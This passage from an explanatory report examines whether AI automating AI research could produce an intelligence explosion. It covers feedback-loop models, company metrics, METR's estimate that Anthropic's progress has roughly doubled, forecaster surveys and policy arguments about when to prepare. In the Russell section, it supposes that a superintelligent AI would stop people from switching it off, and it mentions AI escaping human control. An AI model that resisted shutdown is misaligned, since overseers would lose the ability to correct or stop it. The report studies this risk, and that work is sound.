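- **The effect of ability on research** is about 9% more research productivity for each extra point on the index.

The product is 1 × 6.5 × 0.09, or roughly 0.6, so the loop is too weak to sustain itself. To reach 1, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. The 9% is a rough calculation from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. They also think research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, because OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had risen a hundredfold in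 six months. If effort has grown faster than efficiency, the first number is below 1 and the loop is even weaker.

### How short a generation can get

When r is above 1, the equation implies that efficiency becomes infinite in a finite time, which is impossible. With β at 0.4, this takes about 2.8 years. Nobody working on these models expects it to happen, but how the model reaches infinity matters for estimating how fast a real explosion could be.

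Ord explains this with Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which artificial researchers speed up the chips they run on. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the times add up like this:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years

Speed therefore grows without limit as the four years run out.

Ord shows that this depends on the *generation time*, the time one turn of the loop takes. If each generation takes at least three months, at most sixteen fit into four years, and sixteen finite improvements produce a finite result, however large they are. A system that starts with an ability of 2 and squares it every three months reaches 65,536 after one year and a number with 78 digits after two. This growth is far faster than exponential, but it doesn't become infinite on any date.

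If each generation takes half as long as the one before, ability grows without limit by a fixed date, even if each generation adds only one point. This happens only if the times shrink quickly enough. Suppose instead that generations last 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The third and fourth together take more than half a year, as do the next four, the next eight and so on. The total time therefore has no limit, and at one point per generation, ability is still finite at any given date.

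The usual equation leaves out generation time and assumes that every improvement contributes immediately to the next. That is reasonable while progress is slow compared with the time one round of improvement takes. But in the case with β at 0.4, efficiency is doubling every two weeks by the time the pace has risen tenfold. Large training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, so six doublings would fit into one run. Unless companies could use those gains before the run finished, actual progress would be slower than the equation predicts.

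AI developers could get around some of the obstacles to rapid self-improvement. A more efficient way of running an existing model provides more artificial researchers almost immediately, and companies can keep training a finished model instead of starting again. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies training time and fixed computing power as the two major obstacles, but finds plausible ways around both. More efficient training could also shorten training runs. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much any of this could help.

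Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvement loops take seconds, such as an agent rewriting the instructions that guide it, but they affect only a small part of what makes a system capable and would soon run out of improvements. Others take decades, such as inventing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. He finds it quite plausible that progress would first accelerate as AI replaced slow human steps, then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

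Nobody knows how far self-improvement would go before levelling off, and nobody has come close to the limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that after full automation, efficiency could still improve by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion, which it equates with 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate. With β at 0.4, the lower figure would end the acceleration soon after the pace had risen tenfold.

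Ord's result does not rule out rapid progress. He points out that if automation made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, a decade's worth of progress would still happen every year.

### The measurement that would narrow r most

The most important unknown in Tadepalli's model is the rate of efficiency progress. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other unknowns together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of his simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

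The evidence on this rate is also the most conflicting. Falling prices for openly available models suggest that efficiency improves about 3.2-fold a year, but the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gain that doesn't depend on scale is only about 9% a year. The first figure concerns the cost of running a model, which is what matters for the number of artificial researchers, and the second concerns the cost of training one.

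The most useful figure would therefore be how quickly the leading companies are reducing the computing power needed to do a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. Calculating r also requires dividing that rate by the growth of research effort over the same period, but Tadepalli's figures for running costs cover April 2024 to November 2025, while his figures for staff begin in late 2022. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish their rate of efficiency progress and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. Outsiders have almost no data on how much companies spend running AI agents for research.

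Even with perfect records, it would be hard to separate the effects of researchers and chips, because companies have been adding both at the same time. Ho and Whitfill suggest an experiment that gives research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compares how much each team discovers. If teams with few chips did nearly as well as the others, r would probably stay close to the estimates that ignore experiments. If they did much worse, the lower figures would be more believable. Only a company with a very large stock of chips could run the test at the scale of its best models, and it would have to accept slower progress from some of its teams.

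A good measurement would also need repeating, because r can change as software improves. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited range can prove that an explosion will or won't happen, since low returns could rise later and high returns could fall. He suggests that companies also report their generation times, especially for training new models. An r of 1.3 would be much more alarming if the time between models had fallen from six months to six weeks.

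## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on how much of their research AI does, and the figures rose very quickly in 2026. It is hard to tell from them how much faster AI itself is improving. The best estimate so far comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

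### What the companies count

Chan and colleagues report the two Anthropic measures below. The OpenAI measures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) and also appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Company | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Share of approved code written by AI | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
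| **Anthropic** | Share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| **OpenAI** | Two-to-four-hour tasks that agents complete without human help | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 |
| **OpenAI** | Four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents complete without human help | 13%, March 2026 | 35%, October 2026 |

Anthropic divides building a model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which includes deciding what to try. The share of code mostly reflects engineering, and it counts every line equally, although a one-line correction to the training program can matter more than a thousand lines for an internal web page. The 26% figure is more informative because it refers to work, but it depends on what the company counts as "high-level" supervision.

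To estimate success, OpenAI has an AI system review its agents' sessions and judge whether the agent succeeded and how long a person would have needed, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain, so the published rates describe work that is fairly easy to judge, and agents may do worse on the rest. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so a success rate can stay flat while agents improve if researchers give them harder work.

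An agent that succeeds at 46% of tasks saves less than 46% of a person's time, because someone has to find the failures. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking the agent's attempt takes twenty minutes. If the person redoes every failed attempt from scratch, delegating saves an average of 21 minutes at a 23% success rate and 63 minutes at 46%. Doubling the success rate roughly triples the saving, so improvements in reliability can save proportionally more time.

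People often step in before an agent fails. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to intervene at least once. Success also varies by type of work. In October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. That code matters for an intelligence explosion because it helps determine how many artificial researchers a company can run on its chips.

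OpenAI also measures how much its staff use agents. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. By the November report, the median had risen to $2,400, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. These figures are strong evidence that researchers find agents useful, but they measure effort rather than results. An agent can spend eight hours on a bad idea, and researchers have less reason to economise when the company is paying.

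Agents still do little of the high-level planning. OpenAI sorted their output into six kinds of work: deciding what to pursue, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. That fraction probably understates their influence, because an agent can recommend dropping a project in a single sentence. Agents have also replaced some of the help researchers used to get from each other. Attendance fell at several sessions where OpenAI's engineers helped colleagues with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

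### Why a fivefold gain is hard to reach

If AI did 80% of a job instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go only five times as fast.

But coding is only part of a researcher's work. Suppose it takes half their time. If AI writes 80% of the code instantly, a ten-hour job takes six hours, a speedup of about 1.7 times. If the researcher also spends an hour and a half checking the code, the speedup drops to about 1.3 times.

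The extra code may also be worth little. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. Thomas Kwa suggests in a METR (2026) note on Anthropic's growing code output that AI may speed up some low-stakes programming more than twentyfold, but that this code might be only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. AI-written code may also be longer than necessary, and some researchers may produce it because they enjoy it. Kwa still found it plausible that Anthropic's researchers had become more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

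Making researchers more productive speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because progress also depends on chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's claim that doubling overall progress would require about ten times the productivity gain Anthropic had observed. The table compares Anthropic's claim with other estimates. The last column assumes that each doubling of researchers' productivity multiplies progress by the same factor.

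| Estimate | Productivity gain needed to double overall progress | Overall speed-up if researchers are four times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| **Kwa** | About 3.5 times | 2.2 times |
| **Redwood Research** | About 5 times | 1.8 times |
| **AI Futures Project's model, according to Redwood** | About 8 times | 1.6 times |
| **Anthropic's claim, according to Redwood** | About 40 times | 1.3 times |

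So even people who agreed that AI had made researchers four times as productive could still disagree about whether AI progress was 30% faster or more than twice as fast. The comparison is rough because definitions of productivity also differ somewhat.

### Trials with and without AI

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

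That result applied to early-2025 tools, used by people who already knew their projects extremely well and so had the least to gain from help. METR began a second trial later that year and published the results the following February (METR 2026). Developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster. For both groups, the range of uncertainty included no effect.

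METR thinks these estimates are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and developers who expected the most from AI tended not to take part. Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for a third of her tasks and doesn't affect the rest. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, it saves her a sixth of her time. But if she withholds the tasks it helps with, the trial will show no benefit.

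The two trials don't really conflict, since the tools had improved between them and people had learned to use them. Neither measured how much AI helps a researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI in late 2026. A new randomised trial would be harder to run, because fewer people will agree to work without AI as it becomes more useful.

Surveys avoid that problem, but they rely on the kind of judgments that proved poor in the first trial. In a May survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of the work produced, which can differ greatly. A researcher who makes a chart in ten minutes instead of five hours has worked thirty times as fast, but if she would not have made the chart by hand, she has gained much less than five hours.

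The same month, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report. METR thought the results provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

### Inside Anthropic

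METR's later investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), used much better evidence. METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data on unreleased models, training, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they also interviewed about fifteen employees and accepted no payment, although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

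Taking all the evidence together, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

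When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic might have underestimated its earlier models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, its models might be less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors', in which case the index would understate their abilities.

Including Anthropic's unreleased models also makes it much harder to explain the result as a single jump with no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at the public models could see such a jump when Mythos appeared.

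The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. Soon after Mythos appeared, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gave one possible explanation, an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

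An acceleration of similar size had already happened without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. A separate Epoch analysis linked faster progress on three of four measures to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Human researchers had developed that method, and another such discovery could in principle explain part of the recent acceleration, so the doubling alone doesn't show that AI caused it. METR's attribution depends on its other evidence, much of which is not public.

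Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz thinks this evidence makes a stronger case than the public figures. He may be right, but METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. In favour of the estimate, Mowshowitz says that METR's staff had not expected such a large effect, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

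Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold, while its private central estimate was just below two. Using figures from the private version of the company's report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

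All of this concerns well-specified tasks, so METR's figures don't show that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at choosing a research direction or managing a difficult colleague.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Progress can double in speed without becoming self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI keeps speeding up its own progress even when the company adds no more human researchers or training chips. Anthropic has been adding both, so METR's result cannot show whether the acceleration would continue if the company stopped adding them.

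They estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by 9%, short of the 15% needed, and the gap compounds with each point. If a new model scored ten points higher than the last one, researchers would become 2.4 times as productive at 9% per point, and 4 times as productive at 15%.

The model therefore depends on how much each new system raises researchers' productivity, not on how productive they already are. A company whose researchers are ten times as productive as they were in 2023 could still have a weak feedback loop if its next model adds little to their productivity.

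The 9% is too high if engineers overstate how much AI helps them. If they say a ten-point improvement made them 2.4 times as productive, but it really made them 1.6 times as productive, the true figure is about 5% per point. But Cunningham and colleagues made the calculation before METR published its findings, and the figure may have risen since. The loop was probably below the threshold for most of 2026, but it may not stay there through 2027.

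### What researchers and forecasters expected

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They asked whether AI would automate AI research, how companies would use such systems, and what the risks and remedies were. Twenty of the researchers considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

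Seventeen researchers described a similar path, in which AI would first speed up programmers, then do parts of the research by itself, and eventually run whole research projects. They disagreed about what would follow and when, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. Those at companies can see unreleased systems, which gives them better evidence, but they may also be more inclined to believe in the work they have chosen.

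The interviewees also disagreed about whether companies would share their best research systems. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. Those who expected secrecy often mentioned competition and a shortage of chips. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, which would make selling access a poor use of the chips. Those who expected a public release said that companies need revenue to satisfy investors. Both groups have been partly right, since Anthropic sells very capable models but has stronger ones it hasn't released.

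The sample is not representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found many of the participants through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or recommendations from earlier interviewees. People who dismiss the subject are unlikely to publish on it or spend an hour discussing it.

In a pilot survey from August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute mainly asked how likely it was that AI progress would become at least three times as fast for some two-year period before 2029. They measured progress by *effective compute*, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If effective compute had grown a thousandfold in the six years from the start of 2018, tripling the pace would mean growing a thousandfold in two years. Annual growth would rise from about 3-fold to about 32-fold.

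| | Eight AI forecasting experts | Ten superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| **Progress three times as fast** | 20% | 8% |
| **The same, if AI beats people at open-ended, month-long research projects** | 20.5% | 18% |
| **Each of four extreme events in society** | Above 18% | Below 0.5% |

The superforecasters more than doubled their estimate when they assumed that AI could do month-long research projects, which brought it close to the experts' estimate. Much of the disagreement about acceleration was therefore about whether AI would become that capable. Neither group changed its estimate much when assuming that AI would beat people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks lasting about a day, because many of them already expected that to happen by 2027.

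The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. The extreme events included a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 and world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The gap remained even when both groups assumed AI progress was ten times as fast. The experts generally thought such progress would mean human-level AI, which would transform the economy. Many superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent that, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

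With only 18 participants, one or two people could change these medians a lot. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, though others had done research in machine learning. METR's later estimate for Anthropic is about twofold, still short of the threefold pace. It covers only one company, uses a different measure, and has its own earlier comparison period. To meet the survey's definition, progress would have to average the threefold pace over two years starting no later than about January 2027.

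### Signs that an explosion has begun

Growth in code, spending and the hours that agents work is poor evidence of an approaching intelligence explosion, because all three would also rise during years of ordinary automation. Chan and colleagues want companies to report AI's share of research contributions and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient, which are better indicators. The table adds other observations that would help distinguish an explosion from a single large improvement.

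| What to watch | Suggests an explosion is beginning | Counts against one |
|---|---|---|
| **The speed-up over several generations of models** | It grows from twofold to threefold and beyond, with less time between models | It stays near twofold or shrinks |
| **The computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard** | It falls faster each year | It falls at the old rate despite much more AI labour |
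| **Progress without more chips or staff** | It keeps speeding up | It soon slows |
| **Research decisions** | Agents choose projects that succeed as often as those people choose | Finished experiments pile up while people decide what to do next |
| **Other developers** | Several show the same acceleration | Only Anthropic's scores do |

Cunningham and colleagues provide a baseline for the training row. The computing time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year on average. A sustained rise in that rate to tenfold a year on a fixed stock of chips would be very strong evidence of a software-driven explosion. A single exceptional year would be weaker evidence, because progress also sped up in 2024 without AI being the main cause.

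The clearest test of how far artificial researchers can get without more chips would be to hold the number of chips fixed, but companies rarely leave chips idle or stop buying them. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power its reinforcement-learning teams used for those models fell by 59% in a week. The teams made up about 85% of the difference by moving to other models. To run the test, a company would have to limit the total computing power of a whole research programme for months while its competitors kept expanding theirs.

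## What to do when experts disagree about the date

Governments can't count on an AI company to freeze its computing power for months so that outsiders can learn whether progress will accelerate out of control. They have to decide whether to prepare while some well-informed people expect superintelligence within two years and others think human-level AI is a century away. People who have thought about this choice also disagree about how long preparation takes, what it costs, and whether people would get a second chance after a bad mistake.

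### Waiting for facts

Brooks makes the plainest case for waiting. When IEEE Spectrum asked in 2017 whether he had qualms about machines as intelligent as people, he said he had none. He considered worrying with "zero facts or understanding" a parlour game.

In an essay later that year, Brooks (2017) complained that people imagine AI as Hollywood does, with one new technology in an otherwise unchanged world. In one film, a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper. Brooks expects superintelligent machines to evolve over a long time, among many other intelligent machines that people are already used to. He says we will meet annoying machines first, then "really grumpy" ones, before anyone builds one that wants to destroy us. In the same essay, he praised a proposal for regulating how people use AI but objected to regulating research.

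People have made many technologies safer this way. After an air crash, for example, investigators find the fault and manufacturers fix it. But the method works only if early failures resemble the later danger and there is enough time to learn from them. Engineers could study grumpy machines for years if the takeoff lasted decades, but if it lasted months, the same laboratory might produce the grumpy machine and the dangerous one in the same year. So Brooks's advice depends on a slow takeoff as well as a late date. His phrase "zero facts" is also out of date, since METR can now at least estimate how much AI speeds up AI research.

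### Rees and the insurance premium

Rees shares much of Brooks's caution about dates but wants to act now. In the Edge essay where he writes of centuries, he sides with those who think AI "already needs guidelines" for responsible innovation, as synthetic biology does. He thinks scientists should encourage good uses of their work, resist dangerous ones and warn politicians. He compares a scientist who doesn't care what becomes of her ideas to a parent who doesn't care what happens to her grown-up children.

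In *The world in 2050 and beyond*, Rees (2014) multiplies the probability of an asteroid strike by its consequences, as an insurer would, and concludes that reducing the risk is worth a billion dollars a year. He reaches this figure even though an asteroid big enough to cause a global catastrophe hits only about once every ten million years. He also says that the work of people who study extreme risks would be worthwhile if it changed the probability of catastrophe in the sixth decimal place. With about eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of everyone dying by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average.

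In an interview, Rees imagined astronomers giving a 10% chance that an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2100. He doubted that anyone would propose leaving the problem for fifty years because people would be richer by then and have better technology. He was arguing about climate change, but anyone who sees a similar chance of dangerous AI this century could argue the same way without a precise date.

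Rees thinks people neglect such risks because they have never experienced them. CSER's *Denial of Catastrophic Risks* (2013), a summary of one of his editorials, contrasts our worry about air crashes and traces of carcinogens in food with our neglect of events that would devastate the world if they happened even once. In *How easy would it be to snuff out humanity this century?* (2021), Rees argued that the world was unprepared for Covid-19 partly because people ignored a maxim he credits to the forecaster Nate Silver: the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable.

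Rees thinks caution can go too far. When people feared that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth, he was among the physicists who pointed out that cosmic rays collide in space at much higher energies without doing any such harm. He approved of asking the question, but he also warned that turning down every risky experiment has a "hidden cost of saying no". AI developers, however, have no natural evidence like the cosmic ray collisions to reassure them.

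Enforcement is the weak point in Rees's proposal. His precedent is the Asilomar declaration of the 1970s, in which biologists called for a pause in some genetic experiments and drew up guidelines. Rees finds it encouraging, if perhaps over-cautious, but notes that biology is now a much larger, more international and more commercial field. AI is at least as commercial, and he believes nobody can enforce such rules worldwide. If he is right, guidelines would mainly restrain people already inclined to be careful.

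### Starting from the early dates

The computer scientist Stuart Russell also uses an asteroid as an example in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He says that when to start worrying about a problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers saw an asteroid due to hit in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work. Likewise, if human-level AI might arrive in 2039 and learning to control it takes fifteen years, the work should have started in 2024, even if 2050 is a better guess for the arrival.

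Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, compared such worries to fearing overpopulation on Mars. Companies are already spending heavily to build more capable AI, so Russell thinks a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

The case for starting early is strongest if the first serious failure would be permanent. Bostrom argues in the early paper *Existential Risks* that seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it is "unworkable", because extinction leaves nobody to learn. Brooks responds to this kind of fear by arguing that a machine clever enough to subvert society would understand the trouble it was causing. Russell answers that it might understand and carry on anyway, if its goals left out the things people value. It would also have a reason to stop anyone switching it off, because it couldn't reach its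 goals once it was off.

Some preparation also can't wait until superintelligence arrives. Forethought argues that people can safely leave some problems until then because well-behaved superintelligent advisers could solve them. But agreements to share power have to come earlier, presumably because whoever is ahead by then will have less reason to sign. Decisions may also get worse when people have to make them faster. If the century after 1925 had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision within a day would have led to a course "filled with far more risks".

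### Measures that help in every future

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the two camps will ever agree. They also don't think governments can simply compromise between them, because one camp's remedy can make the other's problem worse. People who fear a superintelligence may want only a few developers, closely watched, while those who fear criminals, monopolies and authoritarian governments using ordinary AI want power spread widely and good tools in the hands of defenders.

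They would therefore put *resilience* first, meaning society's ability to take a shock and keep working. They recommend, among other things:

- requiring companies to report serious incidents, and protecting whistleblowers
- hiring more technical experts in government
- building early-warning systems
- encouraging software makers to use AI to defend their products.

They call such policies "no regret" because they would help whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or something much more dangerous.

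Their advice on releasing models that anyone can download is riskier. They accept that such releases would help if AI is normal but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They cautiously favour them for now, provided governments stay ready to change course. But that readiness is worth much less here than with a subsidy, which a government can repeal, because nobody can recall a model from thousands of private computers.

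The camps agree more than one might expect about concentrated power. Forethought takes a fast takeoff very seriously, but it also wants many parties to keep access to leading AI because it fears that whoever controls a superintelligence could seize power.

### A choice with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how people can disagree about dates and still support the same measure. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and p is the chance that AI causes one in the next ten years if nobody does anything about it. A government can choose between two measures:

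- **A cheap preparation** costs 1 and cuts the chance by 5% of its value. It saves 0.05 × p × 1,000 = 50p on average, so it pays if p is above 2%.
- **A costly halt** costs 100 and cuts the chance by half. It saves 0.5 × p × 1,000 = 500p on average, so it pays only if p is above 20%.

The chance of catastrophe is the chance that powerful AI arrives within the ten years, multiplied by the chance that such an early arrival goes disastrously wrong. Five imaginary advisers might fill in the figures like this:

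| | Median date | Arrival within ten years | Disaster if it arrives | p | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 2032 | 70% | 1% | 0.7% | Neither |
| **Ben** | 2050 | 30% | 20% | 6% | The preparation |
| **Chloe** | 2050 | 5% | 20% | 1% | Neither |
| **Dev** | 2100 | 15% | 20% | 3% | The preparation |
| **Eva** | 2032 | 70% | 40% | 28% | Both |

Ben's and Dev's estimates of the date are fifty years apart, but they want the same policy. Chloe has the same median estimate as Ben but wants a different policy, because she thinks an early arrival is much less likely than he does. Ana expects powerful AI as soon as Eva does, but she wouldn't pay even for the preparation because she trusts the AI to behave well.

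The expert panel's forecasts imply roughly a one-in-five chance of human-level AI by 2039. With the invented costs, and p now covering the years to 2039, the cheap preparation would be worthwhile if the arrival of human-level AI had more than a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster. The halt would break even only if disaster were certain to follow.

The results are sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If other countries ignored the halt and it cut the chance of catastrophe by only 10%, it would save at most 100 even if catastrophe were otherwise certain, so it could at best break even. If the incident reports required by the cheap measure also helped companies fix ordinary faults, and the savings covered its cost, the measure would be worth having at any p. Narayanan and Kapoor intend their "no regret" policies to work this way.

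The preparation is also worth more than the sum suggests if it keeps a later halt possible. A government that decides on a halt in 2028 may not have time to carry it out if it must first find the large data centres.

### Tiny chances and enormous losses

If the loss in the example were a million instead of a thousand, the halt would be justified at a probability of one in 5,000. If the loss were infinite, any probability above zero would justify any finite sacrifice. Some philosophers consider extinction an almost unlimited loss because it would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later.

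Narayanan and Kapoor object to this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God, and add that the probabilities are mostly guesswork. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. In the example, a p of 3% would justify the preparation, but 0.38% wouldn't. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, but even 12% wouldn't justify the halt.

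Track records can't show who is right about such small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one perfect and the other perfect except that it never gives a probability below 1%. Under a standard scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on such estimates, and should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

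A reader replied beneath the essay that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI would increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident of this. When a government rejects a measure like the cheap preparation, it is acting as though the danger were very small or the measure didn't work, even if it refuses to name a probability.

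Tiny probabilities can be used to argue against a halt as well as for one. A halt might start a war over computer chips, or prevent the invention of an AI system that would have stopped a plague. If every imaginable chance counts, the calculation can be used to justify any policy. A reasonable safeguard is to ignore a probability unless somebody can explain how the event would happen and give some evidence for it. The chance of human-level AI by 2039 easily meets that standard. The chance that it would then escape human control is harder to judge, and most of the real disagreement about a halt is about that chance.

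### What a delay gives up

The invented figure for the harm of a halt has to include everything people lose by waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could find cures for disease and ageing.

His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if it doesn't kill everyone at once. If x is the chance that it does, building it immediately raises life expectancy when:

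(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If the machine's medicine raised the 40 years only to 60, the limit would fall to 33%. If safety research makes a later launch less dangerous, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the danger starts very high and falls slowly. He would move quickly until such a system exists and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, because researchers can learn more from testing the system itself.

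The result depends heavily on whose lives count. Bostrom considers only people alive now. He notes that his earlier work, which also counted future generations, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. The benefits might also come more slowly than the model assumes. If new treatments still needed ten years of trials, fewer of the people now dying would live to receive them. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

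The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. Unlike a patient, whoever launches a superintelligence accepts the risk on everyone's behalf. Rees raises this problem about the Cold War when he wonders what odds of nuclear war most Europeans would have accepted if asked. He wouldn't have accepted even a one-in-six chance of nuclear war to save Western Europe from Soviet domination.

Delays also carry risks. Bostrom warns that people who decide an early pause was pointless may refuse a later one that would have helped. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly when it ended. These dangers grow with the length of the pause, and some proposed pauses are long. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040,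 more than a decade after its members think it could arrive.

### Agreeing on a trigger in advance

Governments can work around the disagreement by tying rules to an event instead of a date. A government might decide now that if an AI system can carry out a month-long research project without help, its developer must let outside inspectors test it before using it to build a successor. People who expect that ability in 2080 can readily accept the rule because they don't think it will affect anyone for half a century, and it will already be in place if the ability arrives next year, as others expect.

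Agreeing in advance also settles the argument before anyone knows exactly who will lose by it. Once a company has a valuable system ready to sell, its managers will find reasons to think the danger has been exaggerated. Bostrom reaches a similar policy by his own reasoning. He recommends launching when the test evidence looks favourable enough and delaying when it doesn't.

He also sees that the main difficulty is writing the criteria precisely enough. A "month-long research project" could mean refining a known method or inventing a new one, and a system might manage only the first. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold show how hard this is in practice. A developer judging its own system is tempted to give the convenient answer, while an outside judge needs access to unreleased models.

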